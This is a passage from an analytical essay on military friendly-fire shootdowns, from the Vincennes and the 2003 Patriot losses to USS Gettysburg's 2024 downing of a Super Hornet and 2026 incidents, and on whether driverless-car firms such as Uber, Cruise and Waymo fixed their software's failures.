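Most aircraft that look suspicious are harmless, and a missile strike cannot be undone. Before 3 July, American crews had usually dealt with suspicious aircraft without firing. They had challenged seven F-14s from mid-June to early July, and the cruiser USS Halsey warned one away on 2 July. A captain who knew that record could reasonably expect a warning to work again.

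This argument is weak because warnings work only on pilots who hear them. An airliner crew that wasn't listening would behave just like an attacker ignoring the ship, so silence was poor evidence either way. With a high threshold, a ship's crew must also risk their own lives for strangers. Many people would accept that duty for a military crew, but it is harder to ask the same of troops or merchant sailors the ship is protecting.

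Better records could settle part of the dispute. For the Gulf, the Navy would need to count every aircraft that approached its ships, including those that nobody challenged, and note what each turned out to be. It could test how reliable a Mode II reading is by having operators track known airliners out of a shared military airfield and counting the false codes. For Patriot, the most useful figure is the number of objects that the system labeled as missiles but crews did not fire on, along with what each object really was. Uber would have had to log how often its software detected an emergency, how many of those alarms cleared within a second, and what happened when the car braked hard without cause.

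Such records would supply the probabilities, but someone still has to decide how many airline passengers' lives a navy may risk to protect one of its sailors. The published, redacted version of the Vincennes's rules contains no answer.

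## Whether the repairs worked: shootdowns and driverless-car crashes since 2003

Each explanation of the disasters implied a repair. A crew that misreads good data needs clearer displays and more practice, while software that labels jets as missiles needs narrower criteria and a dependable way to recognise friendly aircraft. Later accidents give only a rough idea of whether such repairs worked, because organisations usually changed several things at once and published little about the encounters that ended well.

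### What the Navy, the Army and Uber changed

| What had gone wrong | What changed | Evidence of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Officers on the Vincennes could not see altitude on their large screens | Navy researchers designed a display that plotted each track's recent movements | Published trials with naval officers |
| Mode 4 IFF performed badly in 2003 | The US military moved to Mode 5, a newer encrypted mode | The ships and aircraft in a 2024 shootdown carried it |
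| Patriot crews trusted the software's labels | The Army taught crews to question them | Hawley's account, which adds that training did not become much longer |
| Patriot crews could fire without outside approval | The Air Force had to approve each launch | No further Patriot launches in the 2003 war |
| Uber's software discarded tracking history and paused before braking | Uber kept the history, removed the pause and left Volvo's own brakes on | The NTSB's review and Uber's re-run of the crash data |

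The Navy's trials showed that a better display was possible, but it is harder to establish how much of the design reached working ships. The British board called Patriot's classification criteria too broad, but the Army keeps them secret, so outsiders cannot check whether it narrowed them.

Retrained Patriot crews still made similar errors in tests. Iraq fired no more missiles after the Air Force's approval rule took effect, so nobody learned how many real ones the rule would have let through. There was also little chance to see whether Uber's repairs worked, because the company agreed to sell its self-driving division two years after resuming testing.

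### How USS Gettysburg shot down a returning jet

A much harder test of the Navy's repairs came in the Red Sea on the night of 21 December 2024. USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, fired at two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected, and the second narrowly missed the other. The Navy released a redacted report of its investigation a year later.

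The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier's strike group. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the ship had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refuelling ships had also cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days.

The cruiser's crew took no part in planning the group's first strike on the Houthis, the Yemeni rebels who had been attacking ships. According to Shukla's *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026), the crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. The slides left out the plan for the fighters defending the group and the distances at which fighters and ships would hand over targets to each other.

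The Gettysburg had three systems that could have identified the jets as friendly: IFF, Link 16 (a data network on which aircraft report their own positions) and Cooperative Engagement Capability (a network that combines radar data from ships and aircraft). All three had known faults when the ship deployed. Shukla reports that the ship logged an average of eleven Mode 5 IFF failures a day in the week before the shootdown. In the last five hours, the IFF failed and the crew reset it five times without telling the strike group. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the faults included out-of-date IFF replies and replies that the equipment did not match to the shared radar tracks.

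The Houthis retaliated sooner than the crew had expected, and the carrier group spent several hours fighting off cruise missiles and drones. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to help. The Gettysburg's captain told investigators that the reassignment had surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern, according to Air Force Times. By late evening, observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

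That belief was false, and several things made it hard to correct. A new shift was taking over in the combat information center as the last jets headed home. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the incoming operators did not know the IFF was malfunctioning. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the group's airborne early-warning plane was also faulty.

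At 11:23 p.m. GMT the Gettysburg detected two tracks, which its screens showed as unknown. The watch team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. About a minute later, the crew announced by radio that they were engaging the first track, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

The target, a Super Hornet fitted as a tanker, was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its crew saw the launch and thought the missile was aimed at a drone or cruise missile, until it turned towards them. Roughly 40 seconds after the first shot, the Gettysburg fired at a second jet, five miles behind the first. The second jet's pilot accelerated hard, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the aircraft. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

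### Who doubted the identification

The strike group's lawyer was the first on its staff to notice a problem, seeing friendly "blue tracks" at 11:25 where the display had earlier shown a cruise missile, according to Air Force Times. Then someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The staff's battle watch captain still gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that people did call for a cease-fire, but others ignored the calls or did not hear them.

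An operator on the cruiser may have identified the jet earlier. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a post on an unofficial blog, states that he recognised it from its radar emissions and sent the identification by pressing a button instead of speaking, but the message got stuck in the computer. No official account confirms this. If it is true, it resembles the call of "possible COMAIR" on the Vincennes, a correct identification that did not change the captain's decision.

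The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, and that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

The finding about the admiral sets a high standard, since the two launches were less than a minute apart. There were much better opportunities to act in the hours beforehand. If the crew had reported the IFF failures, the group could have sent the jets home by an agreed route or told the cruiser by voice that they were coming.

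The evidence does not establish that the captain lost his job over the shootdown. Several news reports state that the Navy relieved him a month later, but the Navy also uses "relieved" for an ordinary handover. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) records a ceremony almost two years after he took command. The Washington Times calls this a standard tour. Officials said they had held the people involved accountable but would not publish the details.

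### Comparison with 1988 and 2003

American Homefront Project (2025), in its coverage of the Gettysburg shootdown, named the Vincennes disaster as the last accident of this kind. The Gettysburg case is closer to the loss of the Tornado, although it and the Vincennes disaster both involved the same class of ship, the same weapon system and a room full of people.

| | Iran Air 655, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18F, 2024 |
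|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what supplied the wrong label | The crew | The software | The crew, from tracks marked unknown |
| IFF | The ship recorded the correct civil code, but the crew also read a stray military one | The aircraft's transponder had probably failed | The ship's equipment had faults |
| Links to other units | Task force headquarters relied on voice reports | Radio only, through a neighbouring battery | Modern data links that kept failing |
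| Recent fighting | A gun battle | Iraqi ballistic missile attacks | Hours of missile and drone attacks |
| People with a correct identification | One officer on the ship, and others on USS Sides | None known | The aircrew, the carrier's controllers and, too late, the group's lawyer |
| Official view of the decision to fire | Within the rules, on the information given to the captain | Within the rules | Neither reasonable nor prudent |

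In both the Tornado case and the Gettysburg case, a friendly aircraft coming in to land was mistaken for an incoming missile because IFF did not identify it as a friend. The people who relied on the equipment did not know it had failed, though the faults were at opposite ends of the IFF link. The jets in 2024 also resembled missiles less closely than the Tornado had. Anti-ship cruise missiles usually fly much faster than 300 knots and close to the sea, so the jets' speed and height should have raised doubts.

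An undetected fault in a ship's IFF is dangerous because the operator will treat a missing reply as strong evidence of a missile when it is weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that working IFF gets a reply from 98 per cent of friendly aircraft and that missiles never reply. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. But if the ship's equipment is out of action half the time, friendly aircraft will seem silent 51 per cent of the time, and silence is only about twice as likely from a missile.

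The Pentagon's move to Mode 5 therefore did not fix the problem that the Defense Science Board described after the 2003 war, although Mode 5 may well be better than Mode 4 when it works. After the shootdown, a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board", according to TWZ. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million to correct deficiencies in Aegis. That is hard to reconcile with The Aviationist's statement that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, unless that statement did not cover faults in software and electronics.

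The case also suggests that leaving the decision to people is not enough. The three people who handled the engagement on the Gettysburg had been trained in what the Navy calls forceful backup, which means raising a concern until a superior deals with it. The investigation found that they and others failed to do this. The Navy relies on people more than the Army does. That may still prevent many errors, but that night it left the cruiser depending on a new shift that did not know its equipment was broken.

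The strike group also used "command by negation", under which a subordinate may act unless a superior forbids it. This resembles a weapon's automatic mode. It saves time when missiles are coming in, but the supervisor has to notice a mistake and stop it, and in this case the staff took almost five minutes. Asking permission first would have been safer for the jets but riskier if the tracks had been real missiles.

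The investigators used a stricter standard than Rear Admiral Fogarty had in 1988. Fogarty judged Captain Rogers on what his crew told him, but the Gettysburg's captain had to answer for the "totality of information available", including the state of his own equipment. Rogers might have been criticized under that standard, since the airliner's altitude was available on consoles throughout the room. The newer standard is better for preventing accidents because it makes captains responsible for finding out what information is already available aboard their ships, but it is also harsher because they depend on others for most of it.

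Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, also criticised himself for failing to assess the total risk that poor equipment and lack of practice had created in the strike group. His admission supports the organisational explanation more directly than anything senior officers wrote about the Vincennes.

One shootdown is too little evidence to conclude that thirty-six years of repairs achieved nothing. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and more than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting. Crews stopped many missiles and drones without hitting a friendly aircraft. But nobody has published how many friendly flights passed those ships, so it is impossible to say whether the rate of false engagements has fallen.

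The best-supported repair is to give crews a conspicuous warning when IFF or a data link fails, and to have them stop treating silence as evidence of a threat until the failed system works again. The RAF's reviewing commander asked for such a warning in the cockpit after the Tornado was lost, and the Gettysburg needed an equivalent on the ship. The 15 training initiatives the Navy has begun since 2024 may also help, but it is too early to tell.

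### The jets lost over Kuwait and near Iran in 2026

On 2 March 2026, local time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the American war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". Air Data News pointed out that the statement did not specify what kind of air defenses, though many people took it to mean a missile battery on the ground.

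Two days later the Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three with three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Its sources were three people familiar with initial reports. Tyler Rogoway (2026), in an article for TWZ, found this plausible. One F-15E had fallen with its tail fins missing and its engines on fire, which suggests a small air-to-air missile fired from behind. A heavier ground-launched missile would usually do more damage, and it would be surprising for six people to survive three such hits.

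AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reported that Air & Space Forces Magazine had similar information from its own sources, but that American officials had not publicly confirmed it. In September, data from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, listed the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire (Valduga, 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*). The listing confirms that friendly fire caused the losses, but it does not establish who fired.

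New Lines Magazine presented the incident as a warning about AI systems, though it acknowledged that either a Hornet or a Patriot might have shot down the aircraft. If a pilot fired the missiles, the case is poor evidence about automated batteries. It would instead show that a pilot can misidentify three friendly aircraft in a row without any automatic mode being involved. The article's questions about IFF are better. Three transponders are unlikely to fail independently on the same mission, so a shared cause seems more likely, such as wrong codes, a fault in the shooter's equipment or a failure to check. No published finding identifies the cause.

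The latest loss is even less clear. An American F-16 went down near the coast of Oman on 4 December 2026. Its pilot ejected and was in good condition. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that US Central Command gave its first public explanation two days later, blaming "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" after Iranian drone and missile attacks on shipping and American forces.

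This assessment was preliminary, and the full investigation is still under way. It was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16 (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Central Command did not say whether a person or software had identified the target, or whether IFF was working.

On current evidence, no Patriot was involved in either incident, so neither tests the changes to Patriot. But both show that modern air forces still mistake friends for enemies when drones, missiles and friendly jets share airspace. Replacing ground batteries with piloted aircraft would not remove the problem.

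### The Cruise crash: a correct stop and a wrong restart

Driverless cars offer a different test because the software acts without an operator in the car. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. A car with a human driver had hit her first and thrown her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked hard but still struck her, then stopped.

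The car then started moving again. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact, although the car had run over the woman from the front. After a minor side impact, the software was programmed to pull over and clear the lane. The car dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 miles per hour, before coming to a final stop.

The rule had a sensible purpose, since a taxi that stays where it is after every bump can block traffic, including ambulances, but it was disastrous when the classification was wrong. In this respect, the crash fits the second explanation of the earlier disasters better than the Uber crash does.

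Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that a side camera could see the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track her after the impact. Like Uber's software, Cruise's failed to use what it had detected a moment earlier. A person whom the software had detected in front of the car just before a collision, and could not locate afterwards, might well have been under it.

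Before the impact, the Cruise car braked better than Uber's had, because it did not wait one second to check whether the emergency was real. This is weak evidence that the industry had learned from Tempe, since Cruise had developed its software separately and may never have used such a pause.

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay put after this kind of collision. In its recall notice, the company estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even one such crash per 100 million miles would be a serious problem for a large fleet.

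Cruise's management failed as well. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and regulators said Cruise had not told them about the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December. California's permits were stricter than Arizona's light oversight, which had let Uber avoid hard questions before its crash, but they worked only after the state learned what had happened.

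### What Waymo's record adds

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has by far the strongest safety evidence. It compared its cars' record over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with that of comparable human drivers. Its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

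The distance is nearly 500 times what Uber's cars had covered on the Tempe route, so luck is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Choosing suitable drivers for comparison is harder. Waymo did the analysis itself and decides where its cars go, so the result depends on how well it matched the roads and conditions. A modest mismatch could change the figure but probably wouldn't explain all of it.

The mileage is less informative about deaths, because human drivers at the American average would be expected to cause about three over that distance, too few for a precise comparison. The record does show that driverless cars can detect and respond to other road users well enough to make injuries much rarer on the roads where Waymo operates. It doesn't show that Uber's repairs worked, because Waymo's cars never ran Uber's software.

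The injury figures do not capture Waymo's weakness in construction zones. In November 2026 several of its cars drove into a closed stretch of freeway in California, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused its freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. The company said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. Its service on city streets continued, with more than half a million rides a week. By the end of the month Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

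These failures caused no collision, so a count of injury crashes would not include them, however dangerous they were to the road crews. They also involved several cars at once. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may still read them correctly, but cars running the same software are likely to repeat the error until someone notices. The two Patriot batteries that both detected the same false missile in 2003 had the same weakness.

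The evidence from cars is therefore more encouraging than the evidence from air defence, at least for ordinary driving. It is much less reassuring for situations that designers did not prepare for, such as a pedestrian under the car or a closed freeway. Waymo can measure its progress because it records every mile and can compare its cars with millions of human drivers, but no navy or army publishes a count of the friendly and civilian aircraft its crews correctly left alone.
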